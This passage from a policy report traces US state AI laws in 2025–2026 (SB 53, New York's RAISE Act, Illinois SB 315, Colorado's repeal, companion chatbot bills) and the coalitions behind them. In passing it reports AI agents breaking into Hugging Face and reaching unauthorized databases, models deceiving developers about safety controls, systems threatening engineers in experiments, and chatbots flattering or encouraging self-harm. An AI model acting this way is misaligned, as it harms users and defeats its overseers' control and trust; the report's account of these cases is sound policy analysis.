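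Whistleblower law has a related gap. It may not protect employees who report that their company released a model in breach of its own safety policy, because such a release can be legal. The group suggested that legislators consider protecting a broader range of reports. It left open whether to cover contractors as well, which would improve accountability but cost companies more.

The frontier policy report recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It said the first reporting rules should cover a narrow set of harms, because too many reports can hide the important ones. It warned against basing thresholds on company size, since small companies such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build influential models. It also advised against using training compute alone, though compute might work as a first filter. The report recommended that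 legislators be able to change both the metric and the cutoff.

These proposals suited both camps because they postponed the question of what standards a model must meet. A group worried about biased hiring software and a group worried about bioweapons can both want companies to publish test results. Bommasani and colleagues also took both kinds of harm seriously, listing bias and privacy violations among the risks with established evidence, and biological attacks and loss of control among those with "unclear but growing evidence". They endorsed no bill. They left out AI's effects on labor and the environmental impact of data centers, which avoided some possible disagreements but gave the ethics camp no support on two of its concerns.

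### How SB 53 works

In April 2025, SB 53 only protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster carried over from SB 1047. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) received no timely opposition to the bill, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. Senator Scott Wiener added the transparency rules in July, three weeks after the frontier policy report came out, and announced them in the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then proposed annual outside audits, starting in 2030 so that the new profession of AI auditor would have time to grow.

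Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under the final law, it must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its model weights and responds to incidents. When it releases the model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used the same compute but had revenue of $500 million or less would have to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. Both companies must report critical incidents and follow the whistleblower rules.

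SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

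SB 53 sets no safety standard for the model itself. A company can choose a weak test, publish it and follow it without breaking the law. It faces a penalty if it fails to publish the required documents, makes false statements, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* points out that SB 53 also creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

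SB 53's incident rules require a developer to tell the state if a model deceives the developer about how well its safety controls are working and this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Wiener's office called this requirement a world first. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

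### What legislators cut between July and September

| Subject | Report, June 2025 | SB 53 in mid-July 2025 | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Publish them, with results of tests before release | Safety protocol, and risk assessments for each new foundation model | Framework, and summaries of assessments for models above 10^26 operations |
| Internal use of models | Some oversight | Published risk assessments, with redactions | Confidential summaries for the state |
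| Outside evaluation | Legal protection for researchers; independent checks on companies' claims | Annual audits from 2030 | Disclosure of how far outsiders took part |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering more kinds of report and more people | Employees and some contractors | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents |
| Incidents | Compulsory reports from developers, optional ones from users | Same; any theft of model weights counts | Same; theft counts only if it leads to death or injury |
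| Changes in scope | Keep both the threshold and the measure flexible | Attorney General can redefine who is covered | Department of Technology can only advise legislators |
| Maximum penalty | No figure | $10 million | $1 million |

Legislators cut provisions from SB 53 in stages. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the September 2 text no longer mentions audits but still describes protection for contractors, which the September 5 amendments removed. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened it after the technology industry lobbied them.

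The loss of contractor protection affects some of the people most likely to notice a problem. A company may hire an outside specialist to test whether its model can help design a pathogen. If the company ignores a dangerous result, SB 53 does not protect the specialist who reports it. It also does not protect an engineer at the company who learns of the result but has no responsibility for safety, although existing law still covers reports of illegal conduct. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized these late changes to who qualifies for protection.

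Without audits, the state will mostly have to rely on the company, or on a protected employee, to tell it whether the company follows its own framework. This is the law's largest departure from the report's principle of "trust but verify". The July text also omitted the report's proposals on training data, downstream effects and a safe harbor for researchers. California already had a 2024 law on training data, AB 2013, but the other two omissions mattered to ethics groups, which often depend on outside research to show that a system discriminates.

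Both sides claimed the report supported them. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted its warning about company size to attack the $500 million revenue threshold. They were right that the threshold departs from the report. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford the paperwork, but not to which companies' models are dangerous. The groups also objected to a $1 million penalty for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

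Anthropic supported SB 53. It wrote to the committee that the bill relied on disclosure instead of "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts" and would formalize what Anthropic and other leading developers already did.

### The supporters in September 2025

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) listed 48 supporters of SB 53 as of September 9, although two of them, Safe AI Future and Secure AI Future, may be the same group. The safety organizations included the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project and the Existential Risk Observatory. TechEquity Action and Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, most clearly represented the ethics camp. The list also included the Omidyar Network, a foundation that funds ethics groups. By the standard used for the other laws, this was an alignment, and it was broader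 than anything in the record on SB 1047.

Common Sense Media, SEIU California and the California Federation of Labor Unions were also on the list. They strengthened the coalition but count as neither ethics nor safety groups.

Some groups on the September list of supporters may have been backing an older version of SB 53. The last amendments had been printed only days earlier, and the Assembly committee's staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Oakland Privacy had supported the bill since April and TechEquity Action since at least mid-July, when it was stronger. An August 7 letter from Encode (2025) and 33 other signatories is firmer evidence because it specifies the July 17 version, which included audits. The Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research signed it, as did the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works mainly on human rights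 and the rule of law. All 34 signatories were still on the September list, though staff may have carried over their names.

The list of supporters did not include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had co-sponsored SB 1047. A newer group, the Secure AI Project, had joined Encode and Economic Security California Action as a sponsor. Also missing from the list were the Electronic Frontier Foundation, ACLU California Action, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Consumer Reports, AI Now and DAIR. None of the missing groups was listed as an opponent either. The eight listed opponents were all business groups.

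Those absences are weak evidence. The Assembly's September 11 list included Anthropic as a supporter and the Chamber of Progress as an opponent, but the Senate's list omitted both. The Assembly's list also had three separate entries for Encode.

### The argument from social media

On September 24, while SB 53 awaited Newsom's decision, Encode, the youth group Design It For Us and 21 other organizations sent him a letter (Encode, 2025). Most of the 21, such as Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Public Interest Privacy Center, worked on children's safety, education or privacy. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor Redwood Research signed.

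The letter hardly discussed catastrophe. The signatories wrote that policymakers had failed 15 years earlier to see what social media would do to young people, and that the same companies were now leading the race to build advanced AI. They argued that the public would have learned much sooner what those companies knew if there had been disclosure rules and whistleblower protections. They cited Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, former Facebook employees who had revealed harms to the platform's users. They added that millions of young people already had direct contact with the most advanced models because the companies were building them into existing services.

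This is a persuasive argument for transparency in general, but a weaker one for SB 53, which would not have covered most of the harms the signatories described. Depression or addiction across millions of teenagers does not arise from a single incident or involve a weapon or a model that escapes control. SB 53 would protect an employee in Haugen's position who warned of such harms only if the company had also broken the law's disclosure rules. Separate bills that year dealt with chatbots and children.

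The letter gave these groups a reason to support a catastrophic-risk bill without adopting the safety camp's view of the future. Ethics groups could use the same reasoning, since their complaints about large technology companies are also about hidden risks and unaccountable power.

### What made the coalition wider

The September cuts cannot explain why most of the nonprofits joined, because TechEquity Action, the labor federation and Common Sense Media had all declared their support before then. Weaker requirements could better explain why groups responded differently to SB 1047, since even in July SB 53 required far less of developers. This probably mattered most to companies and to Newsom. SB 53 had eight listed opponents, against about 160 for SB 1047, and Anthropic's letter expressly praised the lighter approach. Ethics groups had less reason to want weak rules for large developers,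 although the narrower bill may have removed some objections to SB 1047 that they never put on record.

The report better explains why some groups joined in the summer. It gave them an account of AI risk that did not come from a safety organization, and Raji's participation may have reassured some ethics groups. But Oakland Privacy supported SB 53 two months before the final report, when the bill dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute. In 2024, the group had supported SB 1047 only on the condition that Wiener amend the bill.

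Organizing clearly played a part too. The August and September letters share several paragraphs almost word for word, including a four-point account of how SB 53 followed the report. Their introductions differ: the August letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee discusses costs and voluntary commitments, while the September letter to Newsom discusses children and social media. The sponsors apparently wrote one policy argument and adapted it for different partners and readers. The September letter even says in one place that developers would report incidents to the Attorney General, as in the July text, and in another that they would report them to the Office of Emergency Services.

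Most plausibly, the report supplied shared arguments, the sponsors recruited groups to use them, and the lighter duties reduced opposition. The public letters do not show what TechEquity Action or Oakland Privacy would have done without the report, so it is impossible to say how much each factor contributed.

### SB 7 and AB 1018

The ethics camp's own priorities did less well that year. SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act" by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated decision systems and barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it. Newsom vetoed the bill in October, two weeks after signing SB 53, saying its restrictions and notice rules were too broad.

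AB 1018 was Bauer-Kahan's successor to AB 2930, the discrimination bill that died in 2024. It covered consequential decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. It passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate in September 2025. Economic Security California Action backed both AB 1018 and SB 53. No safety organization is known to have opposed SB 7 or AB 1018.

For the second year running, the catastrophic-risk bill got further than the discrimination bill. The number of businesses affected probably explains much of the difference. SB 53's main duties fall on a handful of very large developers, several of which already published similar documents, and impose nothing on hospitals, banks or supermarket chains. SB 7 would have applied to any employer that used such software, and AB 1018 to companies and public agencies across much of the economy.

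In 2026 the legislature revived the idea behind SB 7 by passing SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act of 2026", according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The bill was awaiting Newsom's decision in mid-September. It would bar employers from firing a worker solely because of a software score. An employer that relied primarily on the score would need a person to corroborate it and would have to notify the worker, who could ask for a description of the data. By then Newsom had also signed legislation on independent audits, a subject legislators had cut from SB 53.

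### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. There is no clear record of the state penalizing a company under it during the year. Outsiders would struggle to tell how well companies were complying, because incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General do not have to publish their first anonymized summaries until January 1, 2027.

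Cuéllar and Singer helped write GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a review published a year after the law passed. It reported that previously hypothetical risks had become serious, documented concerns, and that models had gained unauthorized access to external databases.

In the best-known case, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Wiener called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In the final text, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 text also included damage to money or property, so it might have required a report if the break-in caused Hugging Face a financial loss.

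Another September amendment, which may prove as important, narrowed the requirement to publish transparency reports. The July text would have required a developer that had trained even one model above 10^26 operations to publish a report for each new foundation model, including those below the threshold. The final law requires reports only for models above it. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less compute as training becomes more efficient, so some dangerous models could fall below the threshold and need no report. The Department of Technology must send legislators its first recommendations on the definitions by January 1, 2027, but it cannot change the threshold itself.

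## Frontier bills in New York and Illinois, and Colorado's discrimination law

New York's legislature passed a frontier-model bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have forbidden companies to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, as SB 1047 would have done in California. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on dropping that ban. Illinois adopted a law like SB 53 in 2026 and added compulsory audits. That spring, Colorado repealed most of a pioneering law against discrimination by automated systems before it took effect.

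### RAISE as the legislature passed it

Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes carried the RAISE Act. It covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on training compute. The bill would have required them to publish safety protocols and disclose serious incidents, such as the theft of a dangerous model, according to Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. Bores told Transformer, in *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, that companies were not living up to the spirit of their 2023 promises to the White House.

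The strictest clause barred a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention.

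If a company's own tests showed that its new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the company would have had to fix the model or hold it back under RAISE. Releasing it anyway could have cost up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Under SB 53, the company can publish a summary of the result and release the model, unless its own framework forbids it.

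No regulator would have approved models before release, so the state Attorney General would mostly have enforced the ban afterwards. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a New York research institute, told Transformer that much would depend on how the Attorney General interpreted the word "reasonable".

An earlier version of the bill, on the New York State Senate website, also required annual outside audits and protected whistleblowers. Gounardes's summary of the version that passed mentions neither. Some supporters apparently missed the change. In November, Dance/NYC's *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) still listed both among the reasons to write to Hochul.

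### Parents, unions and technology critics

The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, co-signed a coalition letter for RAISE on November 17, 2025. The group's account of the campaign (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025) quotes the letter but names no other signatory, so it does not show whether ethics and safety groups signed together. The quoted passage compares AI with social media, which lawmakers left unregulated for over a decade. Adam Billen of Encode, a bridging organization, had made the same comparison in June, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

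More than 150 New York parents wrote to Hochul on December 12. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) organized the letter with the parents' group ParentsTogether and published it. The parents, who belong to neither the ethics nor the safety camp, signed as individuals, most of them with a first name and an initial. Some had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots and social media.

The parents asked for a law that would do more for children than RAISE could. They wrote that a company would have to hold back a model that "encourages self-harm in minors". The bill's definition would have covered such a chatbot only if the harm reached 100 deaths or serious injuries and resulted from a weapon or an autonomous crime. Their argument that companies could keep dangerous test results secret was stronger.

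Other backers had little connection to either camp. Wayne Spence, the president of a state employees' union, wrote an op-ed with Bores, *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025), that focused on biohazards and on AI systems that threatened engineers in experiments. Dance/NYC, which represents dance workers, saw the bill as a basis for later protections against the theft and replacement of creative work. Transformer also reported support from labor groups, startups, investors and Geoffrey Hinton.

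Tech Oversight and Accountable Tech (2025) endorsed RAISE in June. They come closest to being ethics organizations, because both work on corporate power. On the safety side, the clearest sign of support is an appeal on the forum LessWrong, *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, which does not commit any organization. This is too little evidence to count RAISE as an alignment of the two camps. There is also no sign of a split, since the opposition came from business and its allies. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, asked for a veto, and R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* presented a joint letter against the bill.

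### Hochul's rewrite

A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it the following year. In December 2025, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators got some of their provisions restored before she signed the bill on December 19. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

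| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Law from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers with over $100 million in training compute costs | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as the proposal |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours, on evidence of increased risk | Within 15 days, once harm has occurred | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred |
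| Small models trained on a large model's outputs | Covered | No special rule | No special rule |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The revenue test matters most for companies that build powerful models before they sell anything. As in California, a laboratory without revenue needs no safety framework under the final law, however powerful its model. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, also reported that the clause on small models made with a technique called distillation was meant to reach Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

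Legislators presented the 72-hour deadline as a victory over California's 15-day deadline, but it applies to the same short list of incidents that SB 53 covers. Under the final text, published by the New York State Senate, companies likewise must report the theft of model weights only if it causes death or injury. The June bill would have required a company to report the theft of a dangerous model within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt.

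The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services is a more substantial gain. It can write regulations, and it charges large developers for its costs. Before operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement listing its owners and contacts for officials, and renew it every two years. Privately held companies must name every owner with a stake of 5% or more. The law also requires somewhat fuller safety plans. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) notes that developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, whereas the governor had proposed that they describe how they approach it.

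In her approval memo, Hochul objected that the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair criticism of the bill's ban, which depended on the word "unreasonable". It does not explain why fines for repeat violations fell by 90%, or why a revenue test replaced one based on compute spending, since compute spending was no vaguer than revenue.

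The timing suggests that industry money may have influenced Hochul's proposal. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms that includes Andreessen Horowitz, spent at least $300,000 fighting AI bills in New York that year. In the week of Hochul's proposal, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. The only evidence of Hochul's motive is a guess by an anonymous person who had seen her edits and told Lapowsky that the fund had probably scared her. Her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions, and Bores had himself held a fundraiser that brought her campaign $250,000.

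The bill's supporters judged the result more kindly than they had judged the proposal. On December 15, The Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push for Gov. Hochul* (2025) urged Hochul to sign the bill as passed. Five days later the group celebrated a "key victory" and did not mention the lost release ban. The parents had also asked her to sign the bill unchanged, but their letter predates the deal, as does Accountable Tech's endorsement. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Tech:NYC (2025), the state's technology lobby, instead praised the law for largely matching California's.

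Lapowsky's sources doubted that a near-copy of SB 53 would achieve much, because the large developers already had to obey the original. The final law's additions partly address that objection, but California already requires most of the documents New Yorkers will see.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois legislators began with the same template. They announced SB 315 on May 13, 2026, and before the end of the month the Senate had passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). Developers with over $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents. Only the state Attorney General can sue under the law, for up to $3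 million per violation.

The new element is an annual independent audit of each large developer, starting in 2028. According to Broadband Breakfast, no earlier AI law in the country had required one. California legislators had cut a similar provision from SB 53 the previous summer.

An auditor checks whether the company follows its framework. If the framework requires a biological-weapons test before every release, the auditor can ask for the records and find that the company skipped one. If it requires only a short questionnaire, the auditor checks that someone filled it in. Audits are therefore better at catching broken commitments than weak ones. They still fill a gap in the California and New York laws. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 53, complained that companies "grade their own homework", according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s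 Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

The audits should also matter outside Illinois, because a company that sells one model across the country has one safety program to audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the state frontier laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state.

The main worry in committee was who would be qualified to do the auditing. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor. *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that amendments then set out who could perform an audit, what it should cover and how to protect company secrets. TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Representative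 Daniel Didech answered that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, according to The X Radio, a local station.

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network called the audits an expensive burden on startups with few or no lawyers. The $500 million threshold largely addresses that objection. He also complained that Illinois had broken an understanding that three states would start with the same framework. A year earlier, his group had sent legislators in Albany a memo against RAISE, as City & State (2025) reported. By 2026 the group was defending the milder approach that New York had ended up with.

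OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for SB 315. A month earlier, OpenAI had backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, to shield frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic opposed that bill, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's support for SB 315 was part of a wider strategy. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that the company had built its AI policy around passing a series of similar state laws, which would spare it from meeting different rules in each state.

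Wisor, who spoke for safety concerns on behalf of the Secure AI Project, testified that three leading companies had found their own models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. His organization, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency all asked for changes that went into the amendments. Schweikert's account of the hearings mentions no civil-rights group or union. This is weak evidence that none took part, because anyone can file a position with an Illinois committee through a witness slip, and a news story would not list them all. By the standard used for the other laws, the ethics camp's view of SB 315 is unknown.

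### Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination

Colorado instead regulated AI based on how companies use it. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI Act on May 17, 2024, though he expressed reservations. The law covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about education, jobs, loans, health care, housing or insurance, according to Alston & Bird. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Businesses that used them also needed a risk-management program and impact assessments.

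None of this ever applied. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session and in a special session that Polis called partly for that purpose. They postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, as CFO Dive reported. The US Justice Department asked to join the case. Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser then confirmed that he would not enforce the law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

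By then a bipartisan committee had recommended a narrower replacement, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and Polis signed it as SB 26-189 on May 14. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's law. The new law ends the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the required risk programs, impact assessments and reports to the Attorney General. Companies must tell people when automated technology has played a part in an important decision about them. Someone who gets an unfavorable decision can correct wrong personal data and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision.

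An employer's software might reject applicants over 50 twice as often as younger ones with the same qualifications. The 2024 law would have required the employer to assess the software's effects, which should have exposed the pattern. Under the new law, SB 26-189, each rejected applicant gets a notice and perhaps a review of the decision. But applicants cannot see how others were treated, and the employer does not have to compare their outcomes. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but someone has to discover the pattern before they can challenge it.

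The new law is stricter in one respect, because it drops the old exemption for small businesses that use these systems, according to Alston & Bird. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital-rights group, says that many of the industries most likely to use the technology are exempt and that individuals cannot sue. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) calls the discarded duties "important safety and testing requirements". EPIC supports state laws that protect civil rights, and its statement is a clear defense of the 2024 approach from the ethics camp, though it does not show which groups backed the original bill.

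It is unclear whether safety organizations defended the law. Press and law-firm accounts of the repeal focus on businesses, the governor and the courts, with little about nonprofits of any kind. Indirect evidence suggests that some groups in the frontier coalitions care about discrimination by AI systems. In 2026 Encode joined the Center for Democracy and Technology, Data & Society, The Leadership Conference and several unions in asking Congress to protect workers from AI harms, including discrimination, in a letter the Economic Policy Institute published as *Forty organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*. But the letter was about federal law, and Encode is a bridging organization, so the letter is only partial evidence of where safety organizations stood on Colorado's law.

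### What survived in each state

| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Check on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework | A dedicated state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Colorado, 2024 law | Developers and users of high-risk systems | Take reasonable care to avoid discrimination | Impact assessments and reports to the Attorney General |
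| Colorado, from 2027 | Companies that use automated technology for important decisions | Give notice, correct data and sometimes offer human review | Enforcement by the Attorney General |

In these three states, frontier bills clearly did better than discrimination law in 2025 and 2026. The ethics camp's approach had been ahead for a time, since Colorado enacted its discrimination law four months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The law ran into trouble afterwards, when the businesses that would have to obey it had two years to argue against it.

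RAISE would have held developers responsible for releasing a model that was too dangerous, and the Colorado law would have done the same for companies that failed to guard against discrimination. Both states replaced these duties with disclosure requirements. New York's were still useful to the safety camp because a safety framework describes a whole model and anyone can read it, while a notice to one job applicant in Colorado reveals much less about a hiring system.

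The companies' own interests probably explain much of the difference. New York's legislators wrote into the amended law that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, so it required little new of them. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Colorado's 2024 law would have imposed unfamiliar assessments on employers, lenders, hospitals and insurers, and faced a lawsuit from an AI company and opposition from the federal government. Illinois is the best evidence that a frontier law can get stricter with industry support, though the two companies were accepting an audit of rules they write themselves.

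## Companion chatbot and youth protection bills, 2025 and 2026

By autumn 2025, families in several states had filed lawsuits alleging that companion chatbots, which are designed or used for an ongoing, human-like relationship, had contributed to their children's suicides or self-harm. That September, California's legislature passed two bills in response. Governor Newsom signed the weaker one, SB 243, and vetoed AB 1064, which Encode supported alongside Common Sense Media and the state's pediatricians. The official list of AB 1064's supporters includes no safety organization, but in 2026 the Future of Life Institute began working on chatbots and children.

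### The deaths that put chatbots on the agenda

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), he had grown isolated over months of sexualized conversation with a bot on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters, and had told the bot about his suicidal thoughts. Another lawsuit concerned a 17-year-old autistic boy in Texas who used the same app and had begun cutting himself. When he complained that his parents limited his screen time, one bot suggested that murder could be an acceptable response.

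Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, so a law limited to apps marketed as companions would not have covered his case.

Part of the problem is how companies train chatbots. People rate the answers, and training on those ratings can reward agreement and flattery, a fault known as sycophancy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) cites a study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than human answers did. Users also came to trust the flattering systems more and wanted to keep using them, which gives companies a reason not to fix the fault.

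The allegations in the lawsuits are not court findings. The Setzer case ended in a settlement, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. Minnesota's attorney general estimated that about half of teenagers were using these products, while Common Sense Media reported that nearly three-quarters had tried one.

### What the two California bills required

Senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 243, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064. The table compares the versions that reached Newsom, as described in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) and *AB 1064* (2025).

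| | SB 243 (signed) | AB 1064 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Those that remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a personal dialogue |
| Main duty | Have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content, and tell users who might be misled that the chatbot is not human | Do not offer the chatbot to minors if it could foreseeably do any of several harmful things |
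| Extra rules for minors | A reminder to take a break every three hours; reasonable measures against sexual content | The whole bill concerned minors |
| Who counts as a minor | Users the company knows are under 18 | The same until 2027, then anyone the company has not reasonably determined to be an adult |
| Right to sue | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation | A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent; the Attorney General could also sue |

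SB 243 requires companion chatbot companies to have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, even if the company does not know the user's age. Companies must also remind users they know are minors to take breaks. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a child a chatbot at all if it could foreseeably encourage the child to self-harm. The bill's other prohibited behaviors included sexual conversation, unsupervised therapy, and putting validation of a child's beliefs above the facts or the child's safety.

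Industry groups argued that no general-purpose chatbot could meet this test. In their example, a chatbot gives ordinary weight-loss tips to a teenager who has not mentioned an eating disorder, and the company is liable for encouraging the disorder. Newsom largely agreed. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto, AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), he warned that the bill might unintentionally lead to a "total ban" on minors' use of these products. Bauer-Kahan replied in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that the bill would still have allowed educational tools.

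Newsom's worry was reasonable for chatbots at the time, because nobody can fully predict what a language model will write. But AB 1064 would have applied only to chatbots with all three features in its definition, so a company could, for example, have turned off the unprompted emotional questions for minors and kept offering them a homework helper.

AB 1064 had been much broader in July. It would have restricted AI systems that collected children's biometric data, gave them social scores, assessed their emotions or scraped images of their faces. Rights groups had sought similar bans in the EU for people of all ages. The July text would also have limited the use of children's data for training and protected whistleblowers. Senate amendments on September 5 removed all these provisions, including those closest to the ethics camp's earlier work.

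### The groups that withdrew from SB 243

In mid-July, Common Sense Media still supported both bills. Then amendments of September 4 weakened SB 243, and three days later Tech Oversight California, the state branch of the Tech Oversight Project, withdrew its support. Haworth (2025), in *SB 243*, the group's letter to Padilla, gave four reasons:

- The notices to users and the protections against sexual content were weaker, and the rules for minors applied only if the company had "actual knowledge" of a user's age.
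- Video games and smart speakers were exempt.
- The bill no longer required independent audits.
- Companies did not have to start reporting to the state until July 2027.

*Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Common Sense Media, the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, and Mothers Against Media Addiction also withdrew. The pediatricians feared that the bill would mislead parents into thinking their children were protected. Newsom had similarly warned of a "false sense of security" when he vetoed SB 1047.

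The four that withdrew support for SB 243 are not among its listed opponents. Only three supporters remain on the Senate's September 10 list: the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), a psychiatrists' association and the National AI Youth Council.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), by contrast, moved from opposing SB 243 to supporting it, according to CalMatters (2025), although the Senate still listed it as an opponent. Several trade groups backed SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064, according to Lima-Strong. The American Innovators Network, the startup coalition that had fought New York's RAISE Act, wanted Newsom to veto both bills.

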